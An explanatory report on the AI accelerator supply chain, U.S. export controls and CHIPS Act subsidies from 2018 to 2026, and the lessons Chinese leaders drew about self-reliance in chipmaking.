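# How U.S. chip bans and the CHIPS Act shaped China's drive to make its own AI hardware

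## What goes into an AI chip, and where can the supply be cut off?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nvidia, an American company, sells one called the H200, and China's Huawei sells a series called Ascend. Firms from the United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Europe and, to a smaller degree, China do nearly all the work of producing advanced chips. Since 2018 the United States has used its place in this supply chain to keep Chinese companies from buying certain chips and chipmaking machines, and in 2022 it began to subsidise its own chip industry under the CHIPS and Science Act. China's government wants a domestic supplier for every part of the chain. How far either country's policy can succeed depends on who makes each part and how quickly a buyer who loses a supplier can find another.

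A chip is a piece of silicon that carries billions of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, and the wires between them. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that a single chip often goes through more than 1,000 production steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer. An Nvidia accelerator is a convenient example because the company lists its main suppliers in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

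### Design

Nvidia designs its accelerators and pays other companies to manufacture them. Engineers first specify how the chip should operate in the system around it. They then draw a schematic of the circuits, translate it into a physical layout of transistors and wires, and check that a chip with this layout would work. Until the 1970s, engineers drew chips by hand. Chips now have billions of components, so engineers need electronic design automation (EDA) software to do much of the arranging and checking. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists the American companies Cadence and Synopsys among the dominant suppliers, and U.S. firms held 96 percent of the EDA market in 2019, according to Khan and colleagues.

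Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core intellectual property (core IP), instead of designing every part from scratch. U.S. firms hold 52 percent of that market. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an article for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, attributes another 43 percent to Arm, a British-based company with a Japanese owner. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the U.S. share of EDA and core IP combined at 68 percent. Lin thinks the American lead here may be hard to turn into lasting control, since software and licensed designs are easier to transfer and use than factory machines.

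### Fabrication

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and a foundry is a company whose fabs make chips for others. Nvidia's foundries include Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and South Korea's Samsung. MacroPolo puts TSMC's share of advanced chips at 90 percent. Fabs are so expensive that they account for nearly two-thirds of the chip industry's capital spending, according to the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*.

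The fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc that a specialist company slices from a cylinder of silicon. Japanese firms, mainly Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, had more than half of the wafer market in 2019. The fab also buys photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), photomasks (transparent plates that carry the circuit pattern), speciality gases and cleaning chemicals. According to Lin's figures from about 2021, Japan supplied 53 percent of advanced photomasks, the United States 40 percent and Taiwan 7 percent.

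Fabs build a chip in layers, sometimes dozens, and repeat much the same steps for each. A deposition machine lays a thin film over the wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist. A lithography machine then shines light through the photomask, which lets part of the resist dissolve in the shape of the circuit. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for this step; older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV). An etching machine carves the shape into the film underneath. The fab then strips off the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and polishes the layer flat before adding the next one. In some passes, an ion implanter instead embeds atoms in the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Inspection tools check the wafer throughout, and the American company KLA leads that field. Fabs do all of this in clean rooms because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit.

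Few companies make the machines for any one of these tasks. The shares in the table are Lin's, again from about 2021.

| Task | Leading toolmakers |
|---|---|
| Deposition, plasma type | Applied Materials and Lam Research (U.S.), 91% |
| Deposition, tube type | Kokusai and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 84% |
| Coating with photoresist for EUV and DUV | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 96% |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% |
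| DUV lithography, most advanced type (ArF immersion) | ASML, 91%; Nikon (Japan), 9% |
| Dry etching of conductors | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 84%; Hitachi and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 16% |
| Dry etching of insulators | Tokyo Electron, 60%; Lam Research, 36% |
| Wet etching and cleaning | Screen and Tokyo Electron, 72%; Lam Research, 16% |

Khan and colleagues attributed 44 percent of the overall 2019 market for fab tools to U.S. firms, 29 percent to Japanese firms, 23 percent to European firms and 4 percent to all others.

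Such figures assign a company to the country of its parent's headquarters, as the Emerging Technology Observatory warns users of its data. Counting factories by location gives a different picture. U.S. firms had 33 percent of the fabrication business in 2019, but Evertiq puts the United States at only 10 percent of wafer fabrication. In packaging and testing, the figures are 28 and 3 percent. The years differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the counting method. Both counts matter for cutting off supply, because an export ban works through companies and their technology, while a war or blockade would stop the factories in the affected place.

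### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator processes data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so designers place stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. Nvidia buys its HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

Packaging comes next. In ordinary packaging, a company cuts the wafer into separate chips, mounts each one on a frame with connections to the outside, encloses it in a protective case and tests it. Khan and colleagues describe assembly, testing and packaging as labour-intensive and the part of production with the lowest barriers to entry. Accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its HBM into one tightly connected unit and takes far more skill. Nvidia relies on CoWoS, a TSMC technique, so a single Taiwanese company can both make the processor and own the method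 for attaching its memory.

Contract manufacturers then assemble and test the final products. Nvidia uses Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand. Data centres run the chips in large groups. The Blackwell system that Nvidia launched in 2024, for example, connects 72 accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors in one liquid-cooled design. The last ingredient is software. Programmers write code for Nvidia's accelerators with CUDA, the company's own platform, and Nvidia has built further software on top of it for industries such as health care and driving. Customers who switch to another maker's accelerators have to adapt their code and retrain staff, so a rival chip with the same rated speed may still be a poor substitute for some time.

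### What makes a step a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a product or technology that few suppliers can make and that a buyer cannot quickly replace. The equivalent phrase in Chinese policy documents is *qia bozi*, "stranglehold". CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* uses "chokepoint" more narrowly, to mean an input that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies can currently provide.

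A high market share does not by itself create a chokepoint. Japanese firms have 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around a fab, but Lin thinks other countries could expand production if they had to, because the technology is relatively simple and companies in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China already make some. By contrast, ASML is the only company that builds EUV lithography machines, so a customer who loses access to them has no other supplier.

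Developing chipmaking tools is difficult partly because it takes time. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a wide gap between building a working prototype and producing a machine in quantity with the precision and reliability that a fab needs. Toolmakers close the gap partly through feedback from demanding customers. Newcomers have few such customers, and fabs have good reason to avoid their machines, since one unreliable machine can spoil wafers that have already passed through hundreds of other machines.

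Chipmaking tools also need what CSIS calls "a massive amount of post-sales support". A fab that owns a foreign machine still depends on the maker for service and spare parts, so the supplier's government keeps some leverage long after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department's export control agency, describes one example in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022). When a machine's owner needs a new licence for spare parts, BIS applies the policy in force at that time, even if it approved the machine under a different one. Governments have much less leverage over accelerators, which may need no support after the sale. That, along with their small size and weight, also makes them easier to smuggle.

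The steps in making an AI chip depend on one another. CSIS compares a fab to an airliner, which cannot fly without wings, engines, electronics and landing gear, and concludes that one advanced domestic tool is "nearly useless by itself". A designer needs a foundry to make its accelerator, the foundry needs lithography machines, and the finished processor will spend much of its time idle without HBM. A country that makes nine of ten necessary machines can produce chips only if it imports the tenth, already has enough of them in its fabs, or finds a slower method that does without it. To judge how a country would fare if its suppliers disappeared, its weakest necessary step, together with the stocks and spare parts on hand for it, is therefore a better guide than its average domestic share across the whole chain.

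### Advanced and mature chips

Engineers sort manufacturing processes into generations called nodes, named in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means denser chips, though it no longer measures any physical feature. Denser chips run faster and use less energy for the same calculation, so most leading AI chips are made with processes of 7 nm or smaller, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

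Mature-node chips, usually those at 28 nm and above, go into cars, household appliances and most weapons. The 16 and 14 nm nodes fall between these and the most advanced chips, and are about a decade old. Smartphones, televisions and cars are among the products that depend on them (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). U.S. export rules treat 16 nm as advanced, so restrictions aimed at AI can also cover television chips.

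A shortage of advanced chips would slow a country's AI development and hold back its best phones, while a shortage of mature chips could stop its car plants. Mature chips are easier to make, but their supply also has chokepoints. ArF immersion scanners, the most capable DUV lithography machines, are among the few that can print 28 nm circuits. Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* lists only ASML and Nikon as makers of models fit for mass production.

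### How U.S. rules reach a factory in Taiwan

Suppliers need a licence to supply goods under U.S. export control when an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List is the buyer, intermediary or final user, and the department usually presumes it will refuse. A rule that would extend the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed organisations is on hold until 10 January 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

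The foreign direct product rule extends U.S. export controls to goods made abroad with U.S. technology. It can cover a product that results directly from specified U.S. technology or software, or one made in a plant whose essential equipment results from such technology. Different versions of the rule add conditions about the buyer or what the chip can do.

If a Chinese company designs a 7 nm accelerator and orders it from TSMC, the chip would travel from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, but TSMC would make it with American machines. Since 19 November 2026, TSMC has had to presume that such a chip falls under U.S. control, and it needs an American licence to supply it unless an exception applies. TSMC can no longer clear the order by checking the chip's computing power itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law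 firm's guide to the change, explains that a foundry's options for rebutting the presumption depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based, so ordering through a subsidiary in another country does not avoid the problem.

According to TSMC guidance described by The Straits Times, the same customer could generally still order a 28 or 40 nm chip if it used no HBM or advanced packaging. But some companies' Entity List entries carry a footnote that applies the foreign direct product rule. For those companies, a 28 nm chip made with covered American equipment also needs a licence, as does an unfinished wafer.

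## What did the United States do between 2018 and 2026?

In 2018 the United States cut off a single Chinese company that had broken American law. By the end of 2026 its rules applied to every advanced fab in China, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries and to many of the chips they rented abroad. President Donald Trump imposed several restrictions and bargained some of them away, so Chinese buyers had to worry about how far the rules would spread and how long any permission would last.

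### ZTE and Fujian Jinhua, 2018

ZTE, a Shenzhen company with 80,000 employees, makes phones and telecommunications equipment. In March 2017 it agreed to pay $1.19 billion in penalties for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and misleading American investigators. It also accepted a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, which the Commerce Department suspended on the condition that ZTE kept to the agreement. ZTE told the department it was disciplining the employees responsible, but it had paid them full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). The department activated the ban on 15 April 2018.

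The order stopped American producers from supplying ZTE with even common, off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018). Between 25 and 30 percent of ZTE's supply chain was American, according to The China Project's *U.S. Senate clashes with Trump on China's ZTE*. Its smartphones used American chips and Google's Android operating system, and its fibre-optic networks needed American parts. Losing these supplies was enough to stop the company. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased, Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported.

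Four days later, Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Chinese leader Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business because too many jobs in China had been lost. Trump told reporters that Xi had asked him to look into the case (Klein, *Donald Trump says US reconsiders ZTE penalties as favour to Xi Jinping*). His trade adviser Peter Navarro called the resulting deal a "personal favor" to Xi, meant to build goodwill before a summit with North Korea (Detrick, 2018, *Senate Moves to Block Trump's Settlement With China's ZTE*). The Senate voted to block the deal, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law.

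The U.S. Department of Commerce lifted the ban in July, on terms set out in its *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years, it also had to keep a compliance team chosen by the department and answerable to it. The department could impose a new ban during the same ten years.

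In April the department had described its order as a regulatory action unrelated to trade. After Trump rescued ZTE, Chinese companies had little reason to rely on that distinction. A company that followed the rules could hope to avoid ZTE's punishment, since ZTE had broken them and lied about it, but its supply might still depend on relations between two heads of state.

The Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a chipmaker backed by its provincial government, on the Entity List from 30 October 2018. The company was about to start producing dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers and phones. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) gives a partly commercial reason for the listing, which is that Jinhua's extra output, probably based on American technology, threatened the long-term viability of American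 memory makers. Brown and Lim (2018) add that the department was concerned about the American firms because they supply parts for U.S. military systems.

American prosecutors charged Jinhua with stealing trade secrets from Micron two days after the listing took effect. By then American toolmakers were withdrawing their engineers, and Jinhua's new fab stalled. A federal judge acquitted the company more than five years later, in February 2024. Unlike ZTE, which had lost parts for its products, Jinhua lost the machines and technicians it needed to make any product.

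### EUV machines and Huawei, 2018 to 2020

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV lithography machine from ASML in 2018. The Dutch government had approved the export, but American officials lobbied against it, and the Dutch let the licence expire in 2019. SMIC had not broken a Dutch or American rule and was not yet on the Entity List, so it lost the machine because of the processes it might have used it to develop. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to a customer in mainland China.

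Huawei was a much larger target than ZTE. In January 2019 American prosecutors charged it with bank fraud and violating sanctions on Iran, and in May the Commerce Department put it and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. The immediate damage was limited because Commerce issued temporary licences for some transactions, and suppliers could still ship many foreign-made goods if controlled American content made up no more than 25 percent of their value. TSMC therefore kept making the chips Huawei designed, including its phone processors and first Ascend accelerators, and Huawei meanwhile built up stocks.

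The Commerce Department restricted Huawei's access to foreign-made chips in two steps in 2020. In May it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips until August, when the department extended the rule to cover those if the supplier knew that Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, that November, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021.

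In late 2020 the Commerce Department allowed the American company Qualcomm to sell Huawei chips for older 4G phones, but in 2024 it revoked licences that Qualcomm and Intel held to supply Huawei. In December 2020 it also added SMIC, the obvious domestic replacement for TSMC, to the Entity List. The department would normally refuse licences to sell SMIC equipment that only a fab working at 10 nm or below would need. Huawei's case gave Chinese chip designers reason to distrust any foundry that used American machines, which included practically every advanced foundry in the world.

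### The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion for the chip industry, of which $39 billion was for building and equipping factories in the United States. Another $11 billion went to research and development under the Commerce Department, and the rest to defence projects, cooperation with allies and training. The act also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company invests in factories that make chips or chipmaking tools. This credit has no overall cap, so its cost depends on how much companies invest.

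Companies that accepted the money also accepted limits on their business in China, known as guardrails. For ten years after an award, the recipient may not take part in a significant transaction that materially expands chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department set the thresholds in a rule of September 2023:

- At a fab for advanced chips, a material expansion is an increase in capacity of more than 5 percent through new clean rooms, production lines or other physical space. Replacing machines and improving efficiency in the existing space do not count.
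- At an existing fab for "legacy" chips, which for processors means 28 nm and older, the recipient may add up to 10 percent.
- A new legacy fab, or a larger expansion, is allowed only if at least 85 percent of its output goes into final products used in the host country. The recipient must notify the department first.

A company that violates these limits may have to repay its whole award. A separate provision lets the department recover the money if a recipient knowingly does joint research with certain Chinese organisations, or licenses technology to them, in fields that raise national security concerns. The tax credit has its own ten-year rule on expansion, which also binds companies that claim the credit without taking a grant.

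These conditions mattered most for the foreign companies that make chips in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all had fabs there and won American grants. Because of the guardrails, China could no longer expect these companies to build their next advanced fabs in the country, though Chinese customers did not lose any chips. The 85 percent test steered new mature-chip capacity towards the Chinese market rather than exports.

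By the time Biden left office in January 2025, his officials had signed binding awards worth more than $33 billion. Companies would receive the money in instalments as they met construction and production targets, so most of the payments were left to the Trump administration. In March 2025, Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress instead raised the tax credit to 35 percent for factories and equipment that enter service after 2025, but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026.

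The administration also changed what the government received for its grants. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paying with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a related defence programme. That month the Commerce Department also moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that Biden's officials had chosen to run a national chip research centre. The subsidies continued, but with more emphasis on the tax credit and government shareholdings.

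### Controls on a whole country, October 2022

On 7 October 2022, two months after Biden signed the CHIPS Act, the Commerce Department issued controls that applied to China as a whole. Exporters had mainly needed to check whether a customer was on a list, but now they also had to check what the goods could do and what kind of fab would use them.

The rules for fabs covered equipment, parts and services. A supplier needed a licence if it knew that its goods would help a fab in China make logic chips (processors), DRAM or NAND flash beyond certain thresholds. NAND flash is memory that keeps data when the power is off. Its threshold was based on the number of layers of memory cells, since more layers mean more storage. The DRAM threshold was based on half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeated features on the chip. The thresholds were close to those of the CHIPS Act guardrails, except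 for logic chips.

| Type of chip | Fab falls under the October 2022 controls | Chip counts as "legacy" under the CHIPS Act guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16 or 14 nm and below, or any non-planar transistor | 28 nm and older |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Half-pitch above 18 nm |
| NAND flash | 128 layers or more | Fewer than 128 layers |

Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it, and chipmakers use them at about 16 nm and below. The definition prevented a fab from avoiding the rule by labeling its process with a larger nanometer figure.

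The department's default was to refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs at these levels, while it considered foreign-owned fabs case by case. It exempted Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC so that their plants in China could stay supplied. At the end of 2025 it replaced these standing exemptions with one-year approvals.

Another provision required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence to support advanced fabs in China, even if the goods involved were entirely foreign. Within days, American toolmakers pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading NAND maker. A fab could now lose the engineers who kept its machines running, even if it had bought those machines legally, which made China's existing equipment look less secure.

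The October 2022 rule required a licence for an AI accelerator if it reached two thresholds, one for how fast it calculated and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100, which exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, reached both. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the same chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second and needed no licence.

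### The Netherlands and Japan join in

Under American rules alone, Chinese fabs could still buy several kinds of machine from suppliers elsewhere. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with Washington to restrict their own tools. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July 2023. It did not name China, but China was not among the 42 countries and regions given an easier procedure. Since 1 September 2023, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced immersion DUV scanners, the NXT:2000i and above.

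In October 2023 the United States claimed control over two older ASML lithography machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese fabs. The Dutch government took over licensing for those models in September 2024. The months between the announcement and enforcement of controls gave Chinese fabs time to buy more machines before supply narrowed, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to about 36 percent in 2024.

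### The tightenings of 2023 and 2024

The Commerce Department rewrote its chip thresholds on 17 October 2023, mainly to catch products such as the A800. It dropped the test for data connections and adopted a single score called total processing performance (TPP). Roughly, TPP is the number of trillions of operations that a chip can carry out per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores

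312 × 16 = 4,992,

just above the new threshold of 4,800. The A800 calculates at the same speed and failed the new test too. A second measure, which divides the score by the area of the chip, covered smaller chips that a buyer might combine.

Nvidia had designed the A800 to be legal to sell to Chinese customers, but within a year those sales had become illegal. Data centres that had planned around the chip could not count on buying more. The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, a provision that became important in 2026.

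On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 organisations to the Entity List, controlled 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product. A Chinese company that could design a good accelerator and find a domestic foundry to make it might still be unable to buy the memory it needed. New foreign direct product rules extended the equipment controls to goods made abroad, but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that had comparable controls or that U.S. officials hoped would adopt them.

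Many of the 140 organisations were Chinese toolmakers, among them Naura, Piotech and SiCarrier. Until then the controls had mainly made it hard to buy foreign machines. Now the companies building Chinese replacements also had trouble buying foreign components, so a Chinese machine that needed an American valve or sensor offered little protection from the controls.

### The affiliates rule and the truce

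A company on the Entity List could often keep buying through a subsidiary that was not on it. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 30 September 2025 would have ended this by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls it the 50% Affiliates Rule. Suppliers would have had to trace each customer's owners, and thousands of Chinese businesses would have faced restrictions without being named on the list.

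The affiliates rule lasted about six weeks. China responded with export controls of its own, the two governments agreed to a one-year truce after talks in Kuala Lumpur in October, and the United States suspended the rule on 10 November 2025. Earlier that year, the United States had also stopped sales of chip design software to China for several weeks, so by November Chinese companies had twice seen it withdraw a broad restriction under pressure.

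The two sides agreed in September 2026 to extend the one-year truce by two months, until 10 January 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods and of export controls on 16 American organisations. The United States extended its suspension of the affiliates rule and of port fees on Chinese ships. Officials presented the extension as time for further talks. Two months is short for a supplier planning next year's deliveries, and the affiliates rule will return automatically unless Washington suspends it again or repeals it.

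### Chinese companies outside China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences to export some advanced AI chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). This opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 there. The department's other measures that year concerned chips that never entered China.

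The licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had applied since 17 November 2023. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration moved part of that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then had reason to ask whether the older requirement still applied to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

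On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement had applied all along. Genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they had, but only "until further notice". By then, Chinese AI companies had bought large numbers of chips through such subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware repeats an estimate of hundreds of thousands, which a single source gave to the South China Morning Post. The estimate is weak, partly because the article gives the unit as chips in one place and servers in another, and a server usually holds several chips.

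Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres owned by others. A U.S. rule issued in November 2026 restricts this. The rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*), which Morrison Foerster confirm happened on 19 November. Reports give different dates because the government released the rule in stages. The official announcement is dated 15 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). The government filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and the Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

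Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. That is a small number for a company training leading AI models, but ample for many ordinary business uses. Data centres networked to work as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a large order among several buildings.

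The rule also covers changes after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for a Brazilian bank and later rents a significant volume of computing power to a Chinese AI company, it then needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The department will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

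Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule appeared during an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. According to Tang, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

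All this happened within ten days of the truce's extension. The truce suspended specific measures, including the affiliates rule, but did not stop the United States from writing new ones.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Supporters have attached the act to the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers it too broad and expects it may slip into 2027, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December. The Dutch government is trying to stop it, and the European Union's trade commissioner objects to export restrictions that one ally imposes on another. If Congress passed the servicing ban as proposed, Chinese fabs would lose ASML's support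 for scanners they had bought with valid licences.

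## What lessons did Chinese leaders draw, and how do we know?

China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry well before 2018, but the American restrictions made the goal more urgent and added to the list of products they wanted made at home. Four lessons recur in Chinese speeches, plans and newspapers: a foreign government can cut off supply overnight, every link in the supply chain needs a domestic supplier, Washington can take back any relief it grants, and other countries should depend on China in turn. The evidence for these lessons is uneven, since Xi Jinping stated some of them himself, while others come mainly from scholars.

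### The aim before 2018

Chinese officials gave prominence to the term "core technologies" in a 2006 science plan. They meant a few fundamental technologies that China had not mastered and could not buy, according to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024). The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its first major policy to support chips and software in 2000 and another in 2011 (Caixin, *China Steps Up Policy Support for Integrated Circuits and Software*, 2020). In 2014 the government created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund.

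Made in China 2025, an industrial programme for ten priority sectors, followed in 2015. It set targets for domestic chip production of 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Defiant Chip Strategy*. Chinese chipmakers missed the first target. *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), a study of the Chinese debate for the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, describes chips as the only one of the ten sectors in which China fell short of its goals.

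The fear of dependence is also older than the ZTE case. CSET points out that in a 2016 national innovation strategy, officials already complained that others controlled certain "key and core technologies". The American ban on ZTE therefore cannot explain why China wanted its own chips. CSIS argues that the ban turned one economic goal among many into an urgent matter of national security. Webster, testifying to a U.S. congressional commission while Washington was still reviewing the ban, said more modestly that it reinforced views the Chinese already held. The two accounts can both be true if the goal stayed the same but became more urgent.

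### Supply can stop overnight

Five days after the ZTE order of April 2018, Xi spoke about core technologies at a national conference on cybersecurity. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, attended, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*. Officials had probably begun planning such a senior two-day meeting before the ZTE order, so the timing is weak evidence of a response to it. Xi then visited chip and fibre-optic companies in Wuhan. Soon afterwards the wider Politburo gave priority to domestic demand and home-grown technology, Frank Tang reported in the South China Morning Post.

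Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the legislature's Standing Committee on AI after its session of 26 October 2018 (CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL*). Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, called the ZTE ban a disaster that China should avoid repeating. He said reliance on imported core electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software had left the country exposed. The lecture is better evidence of what senior officials heard than of what they concluded, because Tan was an adviser and the passage is a small part of a long survey of AI.

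Xi made the same argument without naming ZTE. That autumn he told the Politburo that China must keep critical AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" (DigiChina's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core*). In another speech that year, he said advanced technology was becoming harder to get abroad and that unilateralism and protectionism were forcing China onto "the road of self-reliance". According to CSIS, Chinese state outlets cut the term "self-reliance" from their international editions.

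On 10 April 2020 Xi told the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, a party body that steers economic policy, that China needed at least one substitute for each major product and supply channel. In areas vital to national security, he wanted domestic supply chains that could keep the economy working in "extreme circumstances". *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies...* (Xi, 2021) is the official English text. Covid-19 had prompted the speech, and Xi did not mention chips, so it would be wrong to read it purely as a reply to Washington, although backup suppliers would also help protect China from an embargo.

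Meanwhile, Chinese technology companies, with heavy government funding, had begun to buy more chips and chipmaking machines than they needed. Semiconductor executives told CSIS that they called this "non-market demand". Because stockpiling is expensive, it is better evidence of real fear than a speech.

### Every link matters

A ban on finished chips stopped ZTE, but China could not protect itself just by designing its own. In 2018 Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, published 35 articles on technologies that foreign suppliers could withhold. CSIS counts seven that directly concern semiconductors, and together they cover nearly every stage of chipmaking. The education ministry posted a summary two years later, which CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) gives in English. The journalists described these gaps, among others:

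- **Lithography machines.** The best Chinese machine on show at an exhibition of work from 2011 to 2015 had a precision of 90 nm. Foreign machines had reached "a dozen or so" nanometres.
- **Chips.** Chinese factories mass-produced chips at 28 nm, two generations behind the 10 nm of the most advanced foreign factories. In many types of electronic system, China's domestic share was zero.
- **Design software.** Three foreign companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor, took 70 percent of the industry's worldwide revenue. Chinese programs lacked support for the newest manufacturing processes.
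- **Photoresists.** Chinese display makers imported almost all the photoresist they used for liquid crystal screens, mainly from Japan.

The rest of the list ranges from aircraft engine housings to the cutters that resurface railway tracks. On operating systems, the newspaper warned that phone makers that used Google's Android for free might "have their food supply cut off" at any time. Huawei lost access to Google's services the following year.

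The journalists also found causes inside China. Many companies, including state-owned ones, bought foreign parts because they doubted the quality of Chinese ones, and discoveries at Chinese universities were often not put to commercial use. Unless an embargo removed foreign competitors, a Chinese toolmaker had to persuade customers who were content with the tools they had.

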